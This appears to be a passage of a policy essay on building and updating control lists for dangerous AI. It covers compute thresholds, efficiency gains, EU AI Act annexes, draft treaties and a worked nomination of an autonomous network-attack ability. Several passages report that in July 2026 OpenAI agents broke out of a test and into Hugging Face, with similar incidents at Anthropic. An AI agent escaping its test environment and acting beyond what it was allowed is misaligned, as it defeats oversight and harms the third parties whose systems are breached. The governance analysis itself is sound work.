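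Training on scattered computers shows why somebody might want such a list. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that compute limits work only if a dangerous model needs a cluster of chips large enough for inspectors to find. A good method for training across many small sites would undermine those limits everywhere, and governments could not undo its publication. A narrow entry might read:

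> Experiments in training one model across separate sites are controlled if the run uses more than 10²² FLOP. The researcher must notify the agency before starting the run and before publishing the method.

This entry would reveal little, because researchers already know that such training is possible. An entry for a specific new technique would be riskier, because every laboratory could learn from it that experts believed the technique worked, much as a poisoner could learn from the Novichok entries.

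MIRI's broad categories avoid revealing specific techniques, but they cover much ordinary research. The website's draft includes model designs, data preparation and training algorithms among the methods for creating frontier models, and restricts improvements that would make AI development more efficient. A hospital team that learned to train a scan-reading model on half as many images might have to report the discovery, or stop work, if the technique also helped frontier models.

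The definition also leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. The harness that brought Astra's score to 99.9 per cent did not change its parameters either, so research on harnesses would apparently remain unrestricted.

In the United States, a publication ban would also face a challenge on free speech grounds. In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether information can be secret by law from the moment someone thinks of it. The courts also never gave a final answer in Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption rules.

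Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI agreement, accepts that research restrictions might fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state might not let inspectors into classified programmes even if it had nothing to hide. If AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would achieve much less. His main reply is that few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. The website's draft quotes David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who in 2025 put the number of people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model at "sub-150". This is one executive's estimate of how many people could lead such a project, and many more could contribute a useful idea.

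Barnett also thinks that governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, because better methods would otherwise defeat the compute limits. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a strict compute limit would by itself slow the search for better methods, and the research list could be shorter. But if most progress comes from better data, as another Epoch essay suggests, the limit would help less. Officials would then have to restrict the preparation of training data, which almost every AI company does.

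### Counting compute

A compute entry could read:

> This entry covers any AI model whose training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, including further training and the compute used to generate training data with other models. The developer must notify the agency before starting.

Inspectors can check the developer's estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran. None of the other units is as clear before training starts.

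The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four proposals for international agreements would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

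Because of that uncertainty, Scher and colleagues choose the lowest of these limits, 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²². They estimate that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under their agreement, people could keep using existing models like it, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. A limit of 10²⁷ would have interfered much less with useful work, but it might have allowed a dangerous model.

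Any limit assumes that more compute means a more capable model, which is not always true. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

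Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because developers had learnt to get more from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason through problems. In its illustration, a company that once spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on initial training and the same $2 million on post-training. A compute limit set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch considered GPT-5 an exception and expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

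Developers can also move computing from training to use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU and US thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. He suggests that a developer might match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by training one with 10²⁴ and letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The extra computing would cost money every time someone used the model, but a criminal who needed only one good answer might still pay for it.

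### How fast a compute threshold weakens

Even without such substitutions, developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship with an equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. A threshold limits F but does not stop b from rising. They estimate k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Their estimate of k comes from only three families of models, and the results for individual families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

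Other estimates vary just as widely. An earlier study, covering 2012 to 2023, found a threefold yearly gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculated 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the author combined the data.

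Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the training compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reach it two years later with 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
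| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

MIRI's figure is the highest, but it deserves some weight because it measures how quickly the most efficient developers match a capability that others have already reached, which is what a government worried about a listed ability needs to know. However, the 60-fold result depends on the author's judgement of how much to weight each capability level, and he expected about 20-fold for the following year.

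A strict ban on large training runs might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency came from using more compute, because a few important innovations save proportionally more compute in larger runs. If so, developers who could not increase their compute would also see smaller efficiency gains. But Epoch cautions that the researchers extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models trained with 10²³. A reporting duty would not slow the erosion in this way, since developers could keep training larger models.

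Governments would have to decide what a compute threshold was for before they could update it. If they wanted it to cover only the largest models of the day, they would need to raise it as developers bought more chips, just as the United States raised its limit on computer exports. They would need to lower it every year to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger, and each reduction would affect more small developers and give inspectors more clusters to watch.

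### Why chemical criteria last longer

The numbers in Annex D of the Stockholm Convention describe physical properties, such as a chemical's half-life, which a manufacturer cannot change by adjusting a setting and which stay the same whether or not the chemical is being tested. By contrast, an AI agency could correctly clear a model and find a year later that a new harness had given it an ability on the control list.

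Persistence is also directly connected to harm, because a substance that lasts and builds up in living things keeps reaching people and animals. The connection between 10²⁵ FLOP and harm depends on the methods in use at the time. Negotiators could safely make Annex D hard to change in 2001, but a compute threshold that was equally hard to change might be useless within two or three years.

Of the four criteria in Annex D, adverse effects is the closest match to a dangerous AI capability, and it is the only one without a number. An AI committee would therefore have to rely mainly on judgement. Governments could still write the stable parts into the treaty, such as the harm they want to prevent and the user's level of skill, and let the agency update the test and the compute figure.

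### Testing by compute, controlling by capability

Ansari thinks compute thresholds are still useful as a "pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable. Under a treaty, a developer who trained a model above a set amount of compute would have to submit it for testing, and the model would be restricted only if it had a listed capability. If a large model turned out to be harmless, its developer would lose some time and pay for the tests, whereas a compute ban would have prevented the developer from training it at all.

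The order in which the treaty applies the compute and capability tests matters. If it restricted only models that met both, an efficient developer could build a dangerous model below the compute threshold and avoid the restrictions. If meeting either test were enough, harmless large models would face the same restrictions as dangerous ones.

The agency would need to set the screening threshold well below the compute of any model known to have the ability. If the smallest such model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and efficiency improved tenfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover new models with the ability for one year. If efficiency improved fiftyfold, the top of Epoch's range, the threshold would have to be 2 × 10²⁴ to last a year. DeepSeek-R1 and other models of its size would then have needed testing. This would be expensive, but the agency could give most models only a short automated test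 and save the trials with human volunteers for those that did well.

Some dangerous models would still fall below the threshold, so the agency would need other grounds for requiring a developer to submit a model. A small model might qualify if the developer trained it on a listed model's answers, or if it matched a listed model on general tests. A credible report from a hosting company or a security researcher could also be enough. These rules would catch some of the distilled and specialised models that a compute threshold misses, though the agency might learn of an open-weight model only after its release.

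This arrangement needs few rules on training methods. A duty to notify the agency about training spread across multiple sites would help it count compute accurately, without a ban on publishing or a general list of forbidden research. Governments that wanted to stop AI progress altogether, as MIRI does, would need much more than that. A treaty aimed at particular dangerous abilities could leave most research alone and regulate the resulting models.

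## AI laws that already contain lists regulators can extend

The European Union's AI Act already combines fixed duties with lists that officials can change. Without new legislation, the European Commission can add high-risk uses of AI, change the compute threshold for the largest models and single out individual models. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but the only known additions are two new bans, which legislators made.

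### Adding a high-risk use to Annex III

Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and border control. One listed use is screening job applicants. Companies that provide systems for these uses will have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and other matters.

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that novelty and public concern are not enough to justify adding a use. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

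The comparison with existing entries resembles the test in the 1961 narcotics convention. The limit to eight areas is more restrictive, because the Commission cannot add a dangerous use outside them, however strong the evidence. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would first have to create a new area. According to *Article 112*, the European Commission's page with the text of that article, the Commission must consider new areas by August 2028 and only every four years after that.

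The Commission changes Annex III through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by legislators. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect without a vote in its favour. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. A single government therefore cannot block a change, as it could under the Rotterdam Convention, or opt out of it, as it could under the Stockholm Convention. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though earlier delegated acts stay in force.

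It is unclear whether the Commission can use this power yet. Article 97 grants the power for five years from August 2024, but according to the *Article 7* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 7 itself applies only from 2 December 2027. The Commission's report, however, describes the Act as open to revision even before the high-risk rules apply.

### The first yearly review

Each year the Commission must assess whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changes. It published its first assessment on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The evidence was old by then. The Commission had consulted governments in May and June 2025, collected 547 responses from companies, campaign groups and others that summer, and analysed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, the latest from May 2025. If AI time horizons double every four months, they doubled about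 three times between May 2025 and the assessment's publication.

The Commission proposed no change to Annex III. About a fifth of respondents wanted additions, but many governments thought it was too early to change the list, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems those rules cover. It had missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

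One government and several other respondents raised concerns about therapy chatbots. The Commission found that some count as medical devices and that the most harmful might already be illegal, but that most of the rest fit none of the uses listed in the Act. It decided to monitor them. A wellbeing app also does not obviously belong in any of the Act's eight areas, so the Commission might be unable to add it to the list even with better evidence.

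Another government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. Of the proposals, this was the closest to listing a dangerous capability. The Commission thought existing cybersecurity law probably covered the risk, but it marked the issue for monitoring. Laws against hacking let prosecutors punish an attacker, but they do not by themselves give a regulator control over the model the attacker used.

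The Commission says it needs experience with the Annex III duties before it can judge what is missing from the list. That is reasonable, since nobody has yet had to follow them, but legislators have since postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, which delays that experience too.

### New bans through the Omnibus

The Commission cannot add to the practices that Article 5 bans. Its review found a possible gap in these bans, because the Act did not prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover these systems, since they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

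Parliament and the Council closed the gap through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended several parts of the Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. The bans apply from 2 December, 378 days after the proposal.

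A delegated act would not necessarily be much faster. The objection period alone can take three to six months, and the Commission must first draft the act and consult national experts. But the Omnibus was unusually quick for EU legislation, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The bans passed as part of a bill that was already in progress, and few politicians would want to defend the practices they covered. A ban on releasing a profitable model would probably meet more resistance.

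Adding the two bans through legislation also let politicians reopen other parts of the Act. The same law postponed the high-risk duties and reduced some paperwork. When the Commission changes one entry in an annex, governments and companies have less opportunity to bargain over unrelated duties.

The new bans deal with general-purpose systems better than a rule based only on purpose would. A company may not sell a system intended to produce the banned material. It also may not sell an ordinary image generator that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material without significant technical changes, unless it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to produce the material. Legislators could use the same structure for other dangerous abilities, though regulators would still have to decide which safeguards were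 adequate, which is especially difficult for open-weight models.

### Thresholds, single models and expert alerts

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve.

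Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII sets the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can amend these criteria by delegated act, which gives Parliament and the Council a period to object, but it designates a model by its own decision, without that period. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

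The Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts took up their posts in June 2026, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of members can issue an alert if they suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures from the provider or designate the model, but it doesn't have to do any of these. An alert is therefore closer to a nomination than to a POPRC recommendation, which the Stockholm parties must take into account.

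| Power | Decision needed | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add, change or remove a high-risk use in Annex III | Delegated act | None; the first review proposed no change |
| Change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | Delegated act | None known |
| Change the Annex XIII criteria | Delegated act | None known |
| Designate a model below the threshold | Commission decision | None known |
| Issue a qualified alert | Simple majority of the scientific panel | None known |
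| Ban another practice under Article 5 | New legislation | Two bans, in force since July 2026 |

There is less evidence on the powers over general-purpose models than on Annex III, because the yearly review does not cover them. In July 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP and mentioned no designated model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work without mentioning an alert.

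The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. After a special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the Commission sent both companies on 6 November. That was almost four months after the Hugging Face attack, though the Commission had already sent the largest AI companies more general questions.

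ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learnt of some cases from the press, and she thought companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

A qualified alert would have added little in these cases. The AI Office was already investigating, and both companies' leading models were very probably above the compute threshold, so designating them would have created no new duties. The problem was getting complete information under duties that already applied. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called in an open letter for evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the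 market. They also want the EU to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. Verification would also help officials apply the threshold, which they cannot do reliably if developers misreport their compute.

An alert would be more useful for a small model with an unusual ability, or one trained by a company the AI Office was not watching. The panel had existed for only six months by December 2026, so its lack of alerts is weak evidence about whether it would respond to such a model.

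### Export controls and state laws in the United States

Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets up a growing list of sensitive technologies. Several government departments together identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing a technology, how controlling it would affect American research, and whether the control would keep it from spreading. After public comment, the Commerce Department sets the controls, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

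In November 2018, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology, including AI. It listed neural networks, computer vision and language processing as possible subjects in the AI category. In January 2020 it imposed a narrower control, using a temporary category of its control list to restrict one kind of software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

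Companies can comply with a narrow entry like this more easily than with a control on "machine learning", which would cover much ordinary software and published research. But narrow entries leave most new AI systems off the list. The government imposed its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models by letter, without the public comment that section 1758 requires.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 for reasons broader than this provision.

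New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office to oversee large developers. It is unclear whether that office must review the law's definitions or could change them itself.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker than any of these laws. President Trump signed it with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The reported terms include no list of dangerous models or abilities, nor any criteria for making one or procedure for adding to it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, and it does not cover developers that did not sign.

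### How much legislators are willing to delegate

Legislators have mostly let officials adjust existing categories but kept the power to create new ones for themselves. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can add a use within an existing area of Annex III, but only Parliament and the Council can add an area or a ban. California's officials can only recommend a new threshold. The Montreal Protocol also distinguishes between tightening existing limits and adding chemicals. Governments would probably be just as reluctant to delegate the power to add categories under an AI treaty, especially if a new entry could stop a company from releasing a model.

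The power to extend Annex III is also poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. The annex lists systems by the use their provider intends, and a general-purpose model that can help with hacking may not be intended for that. The powers over systemic-risk models fit better. But designating a model only creates duties to assess and reduce risk and does not ban its release, so stronger controls would need separate provisions in a treaty.

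In 2026, officials facing urgent AI incidents used powers that did not require changing a list. The Commission sent questions, and the US government sent letters restricting two models. These tools are quick, but they give other developers no advance notice of which models or abilities the authorities will control. A company can at least read the criteria in Annex XIII before it releases a model.

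This record is too short to show that delegation fails for AI. The Commission has had little reason to extend the Annex III list while the duties attached to it do not yet apply. Even if those duties begin on schedule in December 2027, a fair test will require a harmful use that falls within one of the eight areas, is missing from the list and is defended by a business with a commercial interest in it.

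## An AI listing procedure worked through

California's officials can only recommend a new compute threshold for the state's AI law. Several draft AI treaties would let an international agency change such a threshold itself. The Council of Europe opened the only binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), that treaty sets no threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as risky.

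### How draft treaties would change their own limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring safeguards above 10²¹. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a framework convention, which starts with broad commitments and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Under *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), government AI safety institutes would audit the largest models, and states would have to pause any model the institutes found unacceptably risky. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The related draft on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same aim but a different voting rule.

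| Draft | What can change | Who decides, and by what vote | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Both compute thresholds | A yearly conference reviews them, and a future agency adjusts them; no voting rule | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI safely, before it lifts the ban; no test for other changes |
| Villalobos and Maas | Duties, through new protocols | States negotiate each protocol and choose whether to join | No set test |
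| Scholefield and colleagues | The compute threshold, and any other measures the institutes add to it | The safety institutes; no voting rule | Audits, before a pause; no test for changing the threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | Compute thresholds, research limits and a list of approved training techniques | Technical staff propose; the United States and China can each veto | A security risk, for immediate changes lasting 30 days |
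| If Anyone Builds It | Compute thresholds and research limits | A majority of the council members voting, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | The same for immediate changes; the agency's own tests also inform revisions |

The missing voting rules could matter a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain whose view would prevail if the American institute judged a model acceptable and the British one did not. They point out that institutes would have to accept one another's results, because an institute may get close access only to models from its own country. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

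Under Scher and colleagues' rules, the council begins with two members, the United States and China. In the website's version, the council has 15 members and ten make a quorum, so six votes could tighten a threshold even if both countries objected. The same council would need a two-thirds majority to exempt an activity such as medical technology, so tightening a limit would be easier than granting an exception. The United States and China would be far more likely to join a treaty that gave them a veto, but each could then use it to protect its own developers.

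A framework convention avoids this argument at the start, but it can take a long time to produce specific limits. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came into force 11 and 22 years after the climate convention they belong to. Two protocols on biodiversity took 10 and 21 years. Long delays are not inevitable, since the Montreal Protocol came into force only four months after its convention. To speed up the process, Villalobos and Maas suggest naming the future protocols in the convention itself and perhaps setting deadlines for negotiating them.

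AI treaty proposals often borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but mostly for purposes other than listing hazards. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals on military AI also draw on it and on nuclear treaties, and often favour limits on specific capabilities that inspectors could verify. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol, a UN guide to treaty reservations, and arms-control treaties such as START.

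The website's draft comes closest to copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing its schedules. Under that procedure, a change passes if the council recommends it and no state rejects it within 90 days. But the draft applies this rule to amendments of the treaty's main text and omits the step that sends a disputed change to a full conference, so a single state could permanently block an amendment.

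### One ability, nominated in April 2026

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had, for the first time, completed its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose an AI treaty with an empty list had already been in force, and Britain had nominated this ability on 30 April:

> The ability to take control of an organisation's computer network through a long series of steps, without human help.

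Suppose also that a listing would require developers to report any model with the ability, restrict who could use it, and get approval before publishing its weights. The table shows how the nomination would proceed under three timetables, assuming that nobody delays it.

| Step | Stockholm Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Provisional listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert assessment | September 2026 | By 29 June 2026 | Before the order |
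| Recommendation | Autumn 2028 | By 29 July 2026 | Not needed |
| Decision | Spring 2029 | 27 October 2026 | 30 April 2026, by the agency's head |
| Legal effect | Late 2030 or early 2031 | 25 April 2027 | 30 May 2026, after 30 days' notice |
| Position at the start of September 2026 | Not yet screened | Recommended, with time left for states to object | In force for three months, if governments had agreed to keep it |

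The Stockholm dates assume screening in 2026, a risk profile in 2027 and an evaluation of controls in 2028, followed by the usual waits for a COP and for the listing to take legal effect. The chemical weapons dates follow that treaty's 360-day timetable for unopposed changes.

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest risk category in the company's own safety framework. This level and the British simulation are different tests, so the designation does not show how much the ability in the nomination had improved. It is also OpenAI's judgment of its own model. Still, OpenAI made the designation before a committee on the Stockholm calendar would have held its first meeting on the subject.

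### What each step would need

Britain would have to start with the institute's full test records, including which tools the model had and how far it got in the seven failed attempts. The institute holds these records, but the developer controls the model and lets the institute test it under an agreement, so the institute might need the developer's consent before showing the details to a committee with members from rival countries. Britain might also be reluctant to nominate an ability found in a product from an allied country. The case could stall at this stage without anyone outside the two governments knowing.

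For screening, the committee would need to know whether the ability existed. Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could complete the simulation, but give only a rough idea of how often. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Members would also want to know whether anyone was defending the simulated network, since a real company's staff might notice an attack and stop it. A second institute could repeat the test only if the developer or its government gave it access.

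The committee would then have to decide whether the ability was likely to cause serious harm. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues describe, says that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Failure is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. Righetti suggests first deciding what result would convince policymakers, then designing a test that could produce it. For this nomination, testers could have the model attack a copy of a real company's network while the company's security staff were on duty.

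Much of the other evidence of harm would not be public. Companies often keep quiet about attacks on their networks, and intelligence agencies may know about attacks that they cannot discuss. Sceptical members could ask for one more study each year, as they did for almost nine years with short-chain chlorinated paraffins. In other work that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Akash Wasil would avoid this delay by requiring developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. They accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of that rule would stop every large model.

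The committee would soon have had a real case to study, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026. The case would have weakened the argument that AI systems could do such things only in a simulation, but it would not have shown that a criminal could get the same help from a product on sale. It would have come two months before screening on the Stockholm calendar, giving the committee more than a year to examine it before deciding on the risk profile. The council would have had days or weeks on the chemical weapons calendar.

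The committee would next have to decide which controls to apply. Security companies can use this ability to find weaknesses in a network before an attacker does, so a listing would need exemptions. Developers could show the committee records of how customers use their models, and security companies could explain what they would lose. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies might use the ability themselves and tell the committee nothing. The Stockholm procedure has a separate stage for these questions, while the weapons convention leaves them to the Director-General's 60-day evaluation and the council. The convention's procedure is therefore faster partly because less work goes into exemptions, and that could lead to mistakes like the one over UV-328 in aircraft.

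Under the weapons convention, a single objection by 27 October would send the nomination to a full conference. If the nomination then took as long as the Novichok entries did, the listing would take legal effect on 21 December 2027. Under the Stockholm Convention's rules, a three-quarters vote could pass the listing, but the United States and China might still opt out.

### Making a provisional listing last

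Under both versions of the superintelligence agreement, the British test might be enough for the agency's head to order an immediate change, which the council would have to approve within 30 days. A second institute would have very little time to get access to the model, repeat the 32-step test and write up the results, so council members would probably have to decide on evidence from one country's institute. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, either the United States or China could end the measure.

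A one-year provisional listing would work better because it would cover the 360 days that an unopposed nomination takes under the weapons convention. The experts could then finish their review while the control was in force. A disputed nomination that took 600 days would leave a gap of almost eight months, so governments should be able to extend the provisional listing once. If the review found that the ability was less dangerous than it first appeared, the control would end without a separate vote to remove it.

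Governments would also need to be able to enforce a listing at such short notice. Miotti's draft would require them to develop and regularly test plans for stopping a training run or cutting off online access to a model. Without that preparation, a listing could take legal effect in May but go unenforced until the autumn.

Even a prompt listing would not have stopped OpenAI from training Astra, because the duties in this example apply only to access and publication. It could have made more difference to open-weight models. If open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in this ability, as Epoch estimates they are in general, someone could have published a comparable model around August 2026. Only the provisional listing would have been in force by then.

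### Signing up to unknown future limits

A government that joined such a treaty would accept limits on systems nobody had built yet, and its own companies might have the most to lose. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher suggests that accepting such limits is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because private companies develop AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and because the more powerful AI systems are also the more dangerous ones. Also, not everyone regards AI as dangerous yet.

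Governments would be more cautious because they could not easily leave the treaty if they disliked a new limit. The draft at If Anyone Builds It would require a state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before withdrawing. Other states could still act against it afterwards, with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

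The best reply is to limit in advance what a listing can cover and what it can require. The treaty could allow listings only for a few kinds of harm, such as attacks on computer networks and help with biological or chemical weapons. A listing could trigger duties to report, test and restrict access, while a ban on training would need an amendment that each state could accept or refuse. Governments could then estimate the worst case before they signed, as members of the Montreal Protocol could. But the agency could not act on a new kind of danger, however good the evidence.

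Villalobos and Maas argue that states find it easier to agree on a framework convention because its first commitments are vague. A listing procedure is somewhat less reassuring, because states that join give up some control over later decisions. But without one, they would have to negotiate a new agreement for each dangerous ability, and the climate and biodiversity protocols show how long that can take. This argument should appeal to governments that want some limits but cannot yet specify them, though it will not persuade a government that expects its companies to stay ahead and wants no limits on them.

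### Treating unlisted systems as approved

A developer could advertise that its model was not on the control list, even if nobody had tested it. Officials might also assume that an unlisted model was safe. Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments treat a treaty's minimum duties as the most they need to do, and delay stronger measures.

Miotti's draft expressly lets states regulate systems below its thresholds and use other criteria, such as dangerous capabilities. That protects governments that want to do more, but it doesn't stop others from using the list as an excuse to do no more than it requires. A general duty not to release a model the developer knows is seriously dangerous would help, since it would apply before any listing, much as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals.

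Scher and colleagues reverse the usual rule by listing approved techniques instead of controlled ones. Developers training a model with more than 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before the training started. Nobody could then mistake an unlisted technique for an approved one. But harmless new techniques would have to wait for approval, and a company might present its model as safe because it had used approved techniques, even if combining them had produced a dangerous ability.

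A public register could deal with the problem with less effort by separating untested models from models in which testers looked for the ability and did not find it. Each negative result should have a date and a description of the test, because a new harness can make the result out of date. Even then, officials should not call a model "safe". Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own view that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

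### Rivals nominating each other's products

The United States could nominate a Chinese company's best model, and China could respond by nominating an American one. Russia similarly answered the Western proposal on Novichoks with its own. The outcome was better than a retaliatory motive might suggest, because Russia dropped the part that failed the OPCW staff's review and governments adopted the rest. A rival also has good reason to look for evidence that a developer would prefer not to find.

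Nominations are much harder to use against a rival state if they have to name abilities instead of models. An American nomination based on a Chinese model would also cover every American model that could do the same thing. The treaty could also require the nominating state to submit its own leading models to the test it proposes. A refusal would suggest that the state was targeting a rival, or perhaps that its own models have the ability too.

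Governments could still write an entry to suit their own companies. A government whose developers keep their models closed might propose controlling only open-weight models, or set the limit at a test score just above what its own developers' models can reach. The review committee should therefore be able to reword a nomination and ask the government why it chose the proposed limit.

Weak nominations could also take up the committee's time and damage a product's reputation before anyone had checked the evidence. The draft at If Anyone Builds It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year per country, unless the council votes to change the number. A treaty could similarly limit how many nominations each state makes a year, and could keep each nomination confidential until the secretariat confirms that it contains test results. But a strict limit could delay a good nomination from a country with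 a capable testing institute, so emergency nominations should not count towards it.
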